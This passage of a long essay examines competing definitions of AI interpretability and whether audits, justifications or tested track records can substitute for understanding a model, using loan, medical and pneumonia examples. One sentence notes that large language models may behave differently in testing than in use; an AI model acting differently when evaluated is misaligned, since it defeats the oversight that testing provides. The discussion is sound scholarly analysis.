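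| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 20 levels | One prediction yes, whole tree no | Yes, if the questions are meaningful | Partly |
| Linear model with 5,000 inputs | No | Yes, though weights can mislead | Yes |
| Network with 16 weights | Yes | No | No |

The tiny network does best on simulatability and worst on everything else, so there is no overall ranking. It also complicates the nested levels of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, because it is simulatable in Lipton's sense but not in theirs. "Simulatability" therefore has two meanings, although Lipton introduced the term to reduce the ambiguity.

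These three models are unusual sizes, though, and the argument would go too far if it implied that no model is ever clearly harder to understand than another. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks people can only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is so limited. A network with ten million weights isn't simulatable under any of their definitions of "reasonable".

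Linear models can also lose decomposability. To match the accuracy of a neural network that works on nearly raw data, a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made inputs. Its weights then measure association with quantities that mean little to anyone.

### The flu vaccination example

A weight can be misleading even when its input is familiar. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity as inputs.

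Suppose a study covers 1,000 elderly people, 800 of them vaccinated, and 1,000 younger people, 200 of them vaccinated. Among the elderly, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the younger people, 2% and 4% do. In both groups, vaccinated people catch flu half as often as unvaccinated people. But most of the vaccinated people are elderly, so 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points. If the developer adds age group as an input, the weight becomes −6 percentage points.

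Both models are decomposable, and each weight correctly describes its model. Someone who concluded from the smaller model that vaccines cause flu would understand the model correctly but be wrong about vaccines. So a model can be transparent in this sense without giving people the kind of understanding they probably wanted.

### What is there to understand?

The usual definition, that a model is interpretable if people can understand it, leaves "understand" undefined. Krishnan also asks what people are supposed to understand. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Against Interpretability*, it could be at least three things: the output itself, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it.

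An applicant who was refused a loan already understands the output, and the bank's formula would show how it was calculated. But the applicant may want to know whether one missed payment is a good reason to refuse someone, and the formula doesn't contain the answer.

Krishnan argues that a causal account of an output is not a justification for it. In a neural network, the causal process "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". In the same way, a person asked why they gave an answer could describe with complete accuracy how their neurons were firing and still not give a reason. Lipton makes a related point about people, who have none of the three kinds of transparency. If we call human decisions interpretable, it is because people can give reasons afterwards, and those reasons may have little to do with how their brains reached the decision.

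Krishnan is right about this distinction, but causal accounts can still be useful for justification. In the pneumonia case, knowing that asthma lowered the risk estimate wouldn't justify the estimate, but it would give doctors a reason not to rely on it. This causal account is useful because doctors can compare it with their medical knowledge, which they couldn't do with a list of network weights.

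Krishnan also concedes that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". That seems the right level of confidence, since the failure of existing accounts doesn't show that a better one is impossible.

### Interpretation as a better explanation

Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, observes that computer scientists describe interpretability in terms of explanation and understanding, so philosophers of science should be able to help clarify it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, had already tried to clarify it. They find Krishnan's claim that the underlying problems have other solutions compelling, but reply that this is no reason to give up on defining interpretability.

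Erasmus and colleagues start by separating explanation from understanding. On one standard philosophical view, to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law and some observations. They apply this view to a neural network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, and that agreed with experts 90% of the time in clinical use. A person could explain one of its classifications by deducing it from every weight in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. Nobody could take in a deduction that long, but its length doesn't stop it from being an explanation. They argue the same for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations, and conclude that complexity can stop people from understanding a network but can't make it unexplainable.

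Interpretation, on this account, is something people do to an explanation to make it more understandable, and the result is another explanation. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish several ways to do it:

- A partial interpretation keeps some part of the original explanation, typically the fact it explains. A total one changes every part, for example by replacing a variable called *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout.
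- A local interpretation explains only some of the outputs that the original explained. If a network has learned to output the absolute value |x|, the simpler formula f(x) = x explains all its outputs for positive inputs.
- An approximative interpretation gives roughly the same answers as the original, as LIME's surrogate models do. An isomorphic one has exactly the same structure in more familiar terms.

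This clears up a confusion by explaining how a developer can have every number in a network and still reasonably want an interpretation. It also gives "explainable" a definite meaning, but that meaning makes explainability almost useless as a requirement, because a bank could explain a refusal by printing ten million weights. Erasmus and colleagues accept that many bad explanations will count as explanations.

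They don't provide an account of understanding. They say a full one is beyond their scope and that whether somebody understands an explanation depends partly on that person's psychology. "More understandable" is therefore about as unsettled as "interpretable" was. A deduction from the weights also isn't a justification, so Krishnan's distinction applies equally to it.

*Machine Learning models as Mathematics* raises a different objection to Erasmus and colleagues, who describe a network's operations as causal processes. Machine learning models approximate functions and seem to be mathematical objects first. The objection applies to the causal and mechanistic explanations but not to the deductive one, though a computer running the network is certainly carrying out a physical process.

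A harder problem is that people who develop explanation methods disagree about what an explanation is. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares four techniques that work backwards through an image classifier and highlight parts of the picture. The simplest treats the explanation as a fact about the model that anyone can calculate from its gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of contributions that add up to the output. Integrated gradients can explain an image only in comparison with a reference image. The paper's labels for these approaches, which range from "logical positivist" to "postmodern", are a stretch, but two highlighted pictures that look alike can be answers to different questions.

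### A separate definition for each domain

Rudin doesn't think a general definition of interpretability is needed or possible. Rudin treats it as specific to a domain, so each field has to decide which restrictions make a model usable by its own people. For example, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) say in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that medical risk scores have to be monotonic, meaning that a score never indicates lower risk as a given risk factor gets worse. A developer can build this property into a model, and a hospital can check for it.

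Grote proposes something similar for medicine, but starts from purposes instead of model structure. For Grote, opacity is a problem to the extent that it may prevent a model from working on new patients or doctors from making good decisions with it. The 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* covers a field that analyzes images of tissue. It defines seven terms and gives each one a core question, an example from pathology and a criterion for evaluating it.

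Physicists have made their own definitions. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's structure and "explainability" to mean connecting that structure to existing knowledge of physics. By these definitions, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because its form stays the same. A simulation from first principles can be fully explainable even if its calculations are too complex to follow easily. Gambhir and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these definitions are good.

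Their scheme reverses the order in Erasmus and colleagues, who begin with an explanation and then interpret it. Under this scheme, physicists must interpret at least part of a model before they can explain it. A physicist and a philosopher could each follow their own definitions carefully and still disagree about whether the same network is explainable.

That is tolerable if each stays in their own field. Once a hospital has fixed a meaning, other people can check its claims, so Rudin's reply works well against the charge that such claims are empty. It works less well for requirements that cover many fields at once, like the European rules on automated decisions. Even within one field, a radiologist, a patient and a software developer can all want to understand the same mammogram classifier, and anyone defining interpretability for medicine would still have to choose between them or treat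 them separately.

### Attempts at a general definition in 2026

Barbiero and colleagues agree with the critics that research on interpretability is "ill-posed", because existing definitions give no way to test for it or design for it. Their January 2026 paper tries to fix this with four conditions, which they call symmetries. The main one requires that a user be able to predict the model's output. The user should always get the same answer whether they translate the input into familiar terms and apply their own mental model, or run the actual model and translate its output.

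This is close to Lipton's simulatability, and checking it directly is infeasible for all but tiny models. Even for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. The other three conditions are supposed to make the check manageable and meaningful. The model should discard information irrelevant to the task, its concepts should mean the same as the user's, and it should have a form the user can reason about.

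Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a model that tends to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can only think in linear formulas can't reproduce it, because any linear formula gives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same total score as (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas this model scores the first two low and the last two high. A researcher who can also think in formulas with a bend in them can reproduce it exactly, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

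The result is precise, but it assumes that the student thinks only in linear formulas. A real student could just memorize the four cases. The framework takes as given a description of what the user can reason about, so a claim about a real person is only as accurate as that description. Much of the uncertainty about what "interpretable" means therefore remains, as uncertainty about how to describe the user.

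In June 2026, mostly the same researchers published a revised theory in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026). It has three premises instead of four conditions: the model and the user must agree on what each concept means, those concepts must fully determine the output, and the model must combine them only in ways the user can handle. Being able to predict the model's outputs is no longer a separate condition. The researchers describe the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, and say that other premises would give different but consistent theories, just as changing Euclid's postulates gives different geometries.

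Given a set of premises, anyone can test whether a model satisfies them, which is what Lipton asked for. But the theory doesn't determine which premises describe what doctors or loan applicants need, just as mathematics doesn't determine which geometry describes physical space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also objects to the use of symmetries. It argues that the framework leaves it unclear how breaking a symmetry would make an actual interpretability method fail, and that researchers who look only for structure that matches human concepts may miss other structure that affects what the model does.

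*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability also lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers first tried to explain networks through single units, and many now use sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. These features are often easier to understand than units, but there is more than one way to divide the activity into features, so the evidence doesn't identify one set as the mechanism.

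Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first settling on a description of it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and their algorithm estimates this from the networks' internal representations. It can show that two networks solve a task in the same way even if nobody can state what that way is. This is useful for comparing models but wouldn't help a person who wants to understand either of them.

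New general definitions were still appearing at the end of the year. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions on how explainability and interpretability relate: that explainability requires interpretability, that explainable models are automatically interpretable but not the other way round, and that the words are interchangeable. Zhong then proposed new definitions of both, with interpretability as the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) instead defines interpretability as an activity, the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

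*Position* (2026) reports a survey with 34 responses in which researchers named 40 explanation methods in six classes. Feature attribution had 24 mentions, spread over 16 methods. These counts are weaker evidence of disagreement about meaning than they appear, because different problems call for different methods. The paper's observation that there is still no consensus on what an explanation is is more directly relevant to the argument.

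### Vague words that still guide action

Interpretability may not need a definition. Barbiero and colleagues cite Murphy's view that it will never have a universal mathematical one, because it depends on the user and the task. Most useful words have unclear boundaries, and it would be odd to hold computer scientists to a higher standard than doctors, who treat people without an agreed definition of health.

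The reply is partly right, but it treats the problem as vagueness when much of it is ambiguity. A vague word, such as "tall", has borderline cases. An ambiguous word has several meanings, and something can clearly fit one meaning and clearly not fit another. The network with 16 weights, for example, is clearly simulatable but clearly not decomposable.

Health is a mixture of this kind too. A person can have excellent eyesight and a failing heart, so doctors measure blood pressure, vision and heart function separately. If interpretability is like health, people who assess models should report simulatability, decomposability and the rest separately, which is roughly what Lipton advises.

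The comparison also shows that the original argument goes too far, because some models get the same classification under every sense of "interpretable". A person can work through the four-line CORELS list, every condition in it has an obvious meaning, and the algorithm provably finds the best list for its training data and penalty. A network with ten million weights has none of these three properties. One can therefore say that the list is more interpretable than the network without first choosing a definition, and anyone can check the claim.

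The ambiguity does harm when a model is interpretable in one sense but not another. Afroogh and colleagues complain that it lets some defenders of explainable AI stay "strategically flexible" when they face criticism. A vendor whose customers can't follow its model could reply that every prediction comes with an explanation. If someone shows that the explanations are wrong, the vendor could then point out that its engineers understand the training algorithm. A customer who had asked for one of these properties by name could hold the vendor to it.

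## The argument that interpretability is only a means to other goals

Few people want to understand a model for its own sake. They usually have another goal, such as reducing deaths in a hospital or getting a loan they were refused. In the second half of *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that researchers should work on such goals directly instead of assuming that they must first make the model understandable. Whether that is good advice depends on the goals and how well other methods can achieve them.

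### What people want interpretability for

Lipton found five motives in the literature:

- People want to trust a model. If trust only means confidence that the model is usually right, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But people may also care which cases it gets wrong. If it fails on cases that humans get right, a human supervisor may still be worth having.
- Scientists want to find causes. A model only learns associations, but a readable one might suggest a causal hypothesis that they can then test.
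- Developers want a model to transfer to new conditions, including conditions that the model itself creates. Borrowers who know how a credit score works can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, which makes them no better at repaying.
- Decision makers want information beyond the bare answer. Lipton compares them to a PhD student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper and hears only the name of a conference.
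- Politicians, journalists and researchers want fair and ethical decisions. An accuracy figure gives them little assurance that a model predicting reoffending doesn't discriminate by race.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues extended the list to nine goals and matched each goal to the people who mainly want it. The last column shows the number of papers they cite for each goal.

| Goal | Main audience | Papers |
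|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility (non-experts can help improve the model) | Product owners, managers, people affected | 31 |
| Confidence (the model is robust and stable) | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | People affected, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Domain experts, people affected | 9 |
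| Interactivity (users can adjust the model) | Domain experts, people affected | 8 |
| Causality | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | People affected, regulators | 1 |

Few of these papers mention fairness or trust, although both dominate public debate about explainable AI. By far the most common goal is informativeness, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say mostly meant extracting information about the model's inner relations. Because this is close to interpretability itself, many researchers were in effect giving the means as the goal.

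Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, searched more than 100 publications and collected 29 things that people hope to get from explainability. They divided these people into five classes: users, developers, deployers, regulators and people affected by the decisions. Developers want to find and fix bugs, while deployers want to comply with the law. Only one of the 29, having transparent systems, is a wish for openness for its own sake. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would help but did not test this.

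Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* draws a distinction that helps to sort these lists. The proximate aim of explainable AI is to explain some aspect of a model to somebody, and the ultimate aim is whatever that person needs the explanation for, which varies with the setting. In medicine, the ultimate aim may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment. In a hiring case that Boge takes from Baum and colleagues, it is to establish who is responsible after an automated system ranks a Black woman last. If an explanation showed that her race and sex had influenced the ranking, the company could hold the employee who acted on it responsible.

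Science is a partial exception because its ultimate aim, according to Boge, is understanding. But scientists want to understand the phenomenon rather than the model. Physicists can sometimes gain this understanding by building a second model that uses familiar physical variables and matches a network's predictions. Boge thinks they may sometimes learn from a network without explaining it at all.

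### Krishnan's argument

The second half of *Against Interpretability* comes down to four steps:

1. People who complain of a black box problem often want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination.
2. They can reach such goals by methods that don't involve anything like an interpretation of the algorithm.
3. Anyone who defines the problem as a lack of interpretability has therefore mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and will overlook the others.
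4. So, where possible, people should state the problem in terms of the goal.

The surveys support the first step well. Lipton gives a simple example for the second. Developers can sometimes get closer to what they want by changing what the learning algorithm optimizes. If missing a tumor is worse than raising a false alarm, they can penalize missed tumors more heavily during training without having to interpret the resulting model.

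Langer and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. They argue that explanations give people information that helps them understand the system, and that this understanding satisfies their wishes. They call understanding crucial for satisfying those wishes in general, rather than one benefit among many. This is a plausible account of how explanations help when they do, but it doesn't show that people need explanations to get the same benefits. For discrimination, there is an obvious way to try to get them without explanations.

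### An audit of loan approvals

Suppose a bank uses a model that its own staff cannot interpret, and 200 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The bank approves 120 people from group A (60%) and 72 from group B (36%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.6. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. Lending has its own rules, but the ratio is calculated the same way. To reach 0.8, the bank would have had to approve 96 people from group B, 24 more than it did. If both groups really had the same chance of approval, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 100,000 such audits.

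The auditors didn't inspect the model. They needed only the decisions and each applicant's group, though banks don't always record the group. So people can detect unequal treatment of groups without understanding the algorithm.

Reading the model might not have revealed that it disadvantages group B. The loan formula used earlier has terms for income, years at address and missed payments, but none for group, so a reader who saw only the formula could easily conclude that it was neutral. To find the disadvantage, the reader would need to know how these inputs differ between the groups, and would then be doing an audit. For this purpose the audit is the better method, as we would expect from Krishnan's argument.

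### What the approval rates leave open

The ratio of 0.6 shows that there is a gap, but not which input causes it. The auditors could look further by splitting the applicants according to how long they have lived at their address:

| Time at address | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | 105 of 140 (75%) | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| Under five years | 15 of 60 (25%) | 39 of 156 (25%) |
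| All applicants | 120 of 200 (60%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |

Among people who have lived at their address for a similar time, the bank approves both groups at the same rate. The whole gap arises because more people in group B have moved recently. Years at address therefore looks like a proxy, an input that stands in for group membership.

The model might instead ignore addresses and use income, and the table would look the same if people who have not moved tend to earn more. Rudin (2021) criticizes a similar inference about COMPAS. Analysts fitted a linear approximation to its scores, found an effect of race after allowing for age and prior offenses, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin doubts that COMPAS is linear, and if it is not, the apparent effect of race could come from the approximation's poor fit.

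Auditors who can submit test cases can get around this by changing only the years at address in an application and seeing whether the decision changes. This doesn't require looking inside the model either, but it is how LIME and similar methods work, so by the usual definition the auditors are producing a post-hoc explanation. Krishnan's second step is less clear-cut here than it was for the approval rates, because the same procedure can be called either testing or interpretation.

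Finding the proxy still wouldn't settle whether the gap is justified. That depends partly on whether people who have moved recently repay less often, and on whether the bank could predict repayment as well without asking how long applicants have lived at their address. The bank can't learn either from the model's weight of 0.2 on years at address. Repayment records would help, but the bank only has them for the 192 people it approved, so nobody knows how many of the other 208 would have repaid. The bank could estimate this by approving a random sample of people it would normally refuse. That experiment is easy to miss if one thinks of the problem as a black box problem.

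The fault may also lie outside the model's calculations. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported racial bias in an algorithm that allocated extra health care to patients in the United States. The mistake was using expected medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. A person could follow every step from a patient's records to the spending forecast and find nothing wrong with the forecast itself.

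Seeing how the model works would help the bank most in repairing it. Without that, its developers can drop years at address, retrain the model and repeat the audit, but an outside auditor can't retrain it. If income carries much of the same information, the ratio will barely move, and the developers will have to try something else. Three inputs allow only a few combinations, but a model with 130 inputs, about as many as COMPAS takes, has 8,385 pairs and 357,760 sets of three. Developers who could see how the model combined its inputs would have far fewer combinations to try.

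### Justifiability in place of explainability

Whether the bank's gap is acceptable is a moral question. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think this is the kind of question that matters to people affected by automated decisions. They propose that these people need a right to a justification rather than an explanation.

Their case depends on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he may have an infection and knows the blood service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

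Models don't have motives, so the term needs adapting. Babic and Cohen (2023) used it in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* for reasons that causally connect a model's features to its prediction. For the loan applicant who scored −0.6, these are the terms of the bank's formula. A normative reason would be that people who miss payments often default and that a bank may fairly decline the risk. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff denies that explainable AI reveals a model's reasons, so it is safer to treat the comparison with human motives as an analogy.

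Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are supposed to give motivating reasons but usually don't. People can give normative reasons for a decision even if nobody understands the model that made it. Similarly, appeal judges assess the trial judge's written reasons and generally don't try to discover what really motivated the decision.

The people who manage a queue for kidneys, for example, could justify a patient's place in it by how much the patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long the patient would live afterwards. They might also refuse to consider race, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue in which 50 White patients in their fifties and in poor health come before 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, and they can reach that verdict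 without knowing how the algorithm works.

They add that if a lottery had produced the same order, one could argue that it was fair despite the result. So the justification can depend on the process, and the people giving it need to know something about that process, though "we drew lots" is much easier to establish than what a network computes. (A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody should accept that defense without checking.)

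In their flu example, too, whether a policy is justified depends on what causes a gap between groups. A health service decides to treat the sickest patients first and discovers that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy may still be justified if the White patients are sicker, but it probably isn't if the service's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Doctors could investigate why the gap arose by examining some of the refused patients, without having to interpret a model.

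Babic and colleagues doubt that software can decide between competing values, so they want people to produce these justifications. They consider justifications most important for sensitive decisions about scarce resources and see no point in them for individual predictions in high-speed trading. For decisions between these extremes, people might have to apply for a justification.

### Two objections from 2023

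In 2023, Babic and Cohen rejected a similar idea, which they attributed to Hadfield. Hadfield argued that a bank with an opaque model could give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as low income, whether or not it was the actual reason. Babic and Cohen replied with two examples.

In one example, a racist judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and each time cites their lack of remorse. Suppose lack of remorse is a proper ground for a longer sentence. Each sentence then has an acceptable justification, but the pattern is still discriminatory because the judge never applies this ground to White defendants. The 2026 proposal can handle this case because it also involves checking whether outcomes across groups are acceptable. An audit like the bank's would reveal the difference in sentences.

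The other example is harder to answer. One navy pilot flies behind another and has to anticipate when the leader will slow down. The leader slows because of thick cloud, but says it was because the distance between the planes had grown. Both are good reasons to slow down, but the follower needs to know the actual one. Otherwise, the next time they meet thick cloud, the follower won't expect the leader to slow, and they may crash.

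A refused borrower is in the follower's position. If the bank cites low income, the applicant might raise it to the average and still be refused, as in the loan example. The bank's reason was legitimate but implied bad advice. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification may offer no usable recourse, and value it partly as a way of respecting the person. Respect is a real benefit, but Krishnan's argument needs a substitute that achieves the same goal as interpretability, and a justification doesn't do that when the goal is to plan one's next application.

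The two papers' views also differ less than they appear to. In 2026, Babic and colleagues still favor readable models for critical decisions. They propose justifiability mainly for models trained on images, text or large medical records, where they think a readable replacement may be impractical or impossible.

### Errors that nobody thought to test for

Krishnan's advice to state problems in terms of goals works best when people can list their goals, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness says they often can't do. For example, an audit compares only the groups that someone chose to compare, so the approval ratio can be a perfect 1.0 even if the model mistreats a group that nobody recorded.

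Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use this example to argue that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust, since it can also reduce it. But being able to read this algorithm gives people a good reason to distrust it.

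If the same rule were hidden in a neural network, an auditor would first have to think of asking about cars. Suppose patients normally have a 50% chance of getting a kidney, and the rule lowers it to 45% for drivers of red sports cars. The auditor would need records of nearly 800 such drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A justification wouldn't expose the rule either, because the people in charge could reasonably cite need, age and survival to a patient without ever learning that the car mattered.

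The pneumonia model is a more realistic case. In principle, a hospital could have discovered the problem with asthma without reading the model, by using it to assign treatment and counting the deaths. But other methods are not an adequate substitute for reading the model if they lead to deaths that reading it would avoid.

Boge cites Duede's argument that scientists may need to know whether a model obeys certain principles before they can estimate its reliability. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* goes further and calls it "crucially incomplete" to think of explainable AI as a set of methods that each serve particular people in particular contexts. It also calls for coordinated research into how trained systems are organized internally. Such research could serve goals that nobody has yet stated, which is a reason not to organize the whole field around known ones.

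These examples don't refute Krishnan's first step, because interpretability is still valuable in them for what it helps people find. But they show that it is an unusual means, since a person who can read a model may notice a problem that affects any of their goals, while an audit serves one specified goal.

That advantage depends on being able to read the model, and nobody would spot the sports car rule by looking through ten million weights. The reader also has to recognize the error, as doctors could with asthma but a programmer might not. Inspecting the model is mainly needed to discover such errors. Once somebody has found the sports car rule, an auditor can check every later version of the algorithm for it by submitting pairs of patients who differ only in what they drive.

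## The argument that a tested track record is enough for trust

A hospital that has tested a diagnostic model on thousands of patients and found it nearly always right may see no need for anyone to understand how it works. Reliabilists would mostly agree. Their view, which goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, implies that people can be justified in believing what they see because eyesight is usually reliable, even if they don't know how eyes work.

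### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as a patient's confidence in a model. A model is trustworthy if it deserves that confidence, and people rely on it when they act on its answers. A patient can trust a useless model, and a doctor may rely on an excellent model she distrusts if the hospital requires it.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines reliance for cases where a person makes a prediction, sees the model's prediction and then chooses one of the two. Reliance is appropriate if the person was wrong and switches to the model's correct answer, or was right and ignores the model's mistake.

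The argument about track records is about whether a model is trustworthy. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) accepts that the public might distrust a medical algorithm that deserves trust, so surveys of how people feel about a model can't show whether it is trustworthy.

Erasmus and colleagues point out an odd consequence of the view that nobody can assess a model's trustworthiness without an explanation. If more accurate models are harder to explain, the most accurate models would be the ones whose trustworthiness nobody could assess. They find this hard to accept, because accuracy should itself count towards trustworthiness.

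### Treatments that nobody could explain

The best-known argument of this kind about machine learning came from the philosopher Alex John London in 2019. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and had used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism was still uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), which opposes London's conclusion, adds examples from other writers, such as penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy. Doctors accept such treatments because patients get better. According to Grote, London wants hospitals to judge models by the same standard, preferably through randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

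Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. Many also expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, more of the people who took them got cancer than in the comparison group.

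London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets the risk to patients. If an opaque model misses 8% of cancers and a readable one misses 10%, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss 20 more of every 1,000 cancers.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar recommendation in 2021 for a different reason. They doubted that doctors could use existing explanation methods to decide whether to trust a model's output for a particular patient. They thought thorough validation, including on data from other institutions, was a more direct way to get what people wanted from explanations.

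The basic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have good reason to rely on whichever model or person is right most often at a task.
2. Tests on past cases can show which one that is.
3. Testers don't need to understand a model to do this.
4. So people can have good reason to rely on a model that nobody understands.

Critics rarely dispute that people can check a black box's answers against the truth without understanding how it works. Some argue instead that being right most often isn't enough for trust, and others that a model's results on past cases don't show how it will do on new ones.

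### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model makes no errors in 3,000 test cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model with a higher error rate would make at least one error in 3,000 cases more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n cases with no errors, the bound is about 3/n.

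This is good evidence, and nobody had to look inside the model to get it. But the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 scans came from only 300 patients, with ten nearly identical scans each, there are effectively 300 cases and the bound is 1%.

The bound also applies to the average error rate over all the cases. If 30 of the 3,000 patients had a rare disease, a perfect record on those 30 only shows that the error rate for that disease is probably below about 10%.

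Most importantly, the bound applies only to new cases from the same population as the test cases. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces different images, the bound does not cover those images. The model also has to behave the same way in testing as in use, which may not be true of large language models.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) mentions two reasons why models that do very well in training fail in practice. Conditions change over time, and models rely on confounders, features that happened to correlate with the right answer in the data. Grote describes a study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were highly accurate but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Testing them on X-rays from the same sources would not have revealed this, because the test images contained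 the same confounders.

### The pneumonia model

A pneumonia model is the standard example of the danger of trusting a test record alone. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because intensive care had saved many such patients in its training data.

Some invented numbers show why held-out data (past cases kept back for testing) did not reveal the problem. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 15% die if they don't, and that 10% of other pneumonia patients die. The model learns to predict 5% for patients with asthma, half the risk of the others. When its developers test it on patients it has never seen, 5% of those with asthma have died, because they got intensive care too. More records from the same hospitals would confirm the figure. The prediction becomes wrong when a hospital acts on it and sends people with asthma home, because 15%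 of them then die.

Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 how researchers had found the problem in an earlier project. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers had also trained a model made of readable rules on the same data. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk. They inferred that the network had learned the same pattern and decided not to use it on patients, because it might also have learned other dangerous patterns that they didn't know about. Although the readable model was less accurate, it exposed a fault in the data used to train both models.

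Reliabilists can reasonably reply that each model should be used only for purposes on which it has been tested. The network correctly estimated how likely patients were to die given the care they normally received, and a hospital could use those estimates to find people who need more than the usual care. Those estimates could not show who would be safe with less care, and nobody had tested the network on that question.

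That rule would have prevented the harm, but people can easily believe they have tested the right thing when they haven't. The researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients who could stay out of hospital, and predicting deaths seemed a reasonable way to do that until they read the model's rule about asthma.

A randomized trial would have tested the intended use directly. Suppose such a trial had 1,000 patients under usual care and 1,000 whose care followed the model, with 100 people with asthma in each group. If the model affected only the patients with asthma, 95 patients in total would die under usual care and 105 under the model. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial would need about 14,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in death rates this large.

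Researchers would need far fewer patients if they compared only those with asthma, of whom five die in one group and 15 in the other. But they would have to choose asthma in advance, or check many conditions and separate real differences from chance ones. And if the model's advice saved 15 of the other patients, the overall result of the trial would slightly favor the model.

Records of each patient's treatment might have revealed the problem without a trial, because a model could have learned from them that people with asthma do badly without intensive care. But it could only have learned this from patients with asthma who didn't get intensive care, and there may have been few of them. Doctors would also tend to withhold intensive care only in the mildest cases, which would make asthma look safer than it is.

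### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of the reliabilist view doesn't depend on test scores alone. Durán and Jongsma call it computational reliabilism and take it from a 2018 paper by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four indicators provide evidence of this:

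- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
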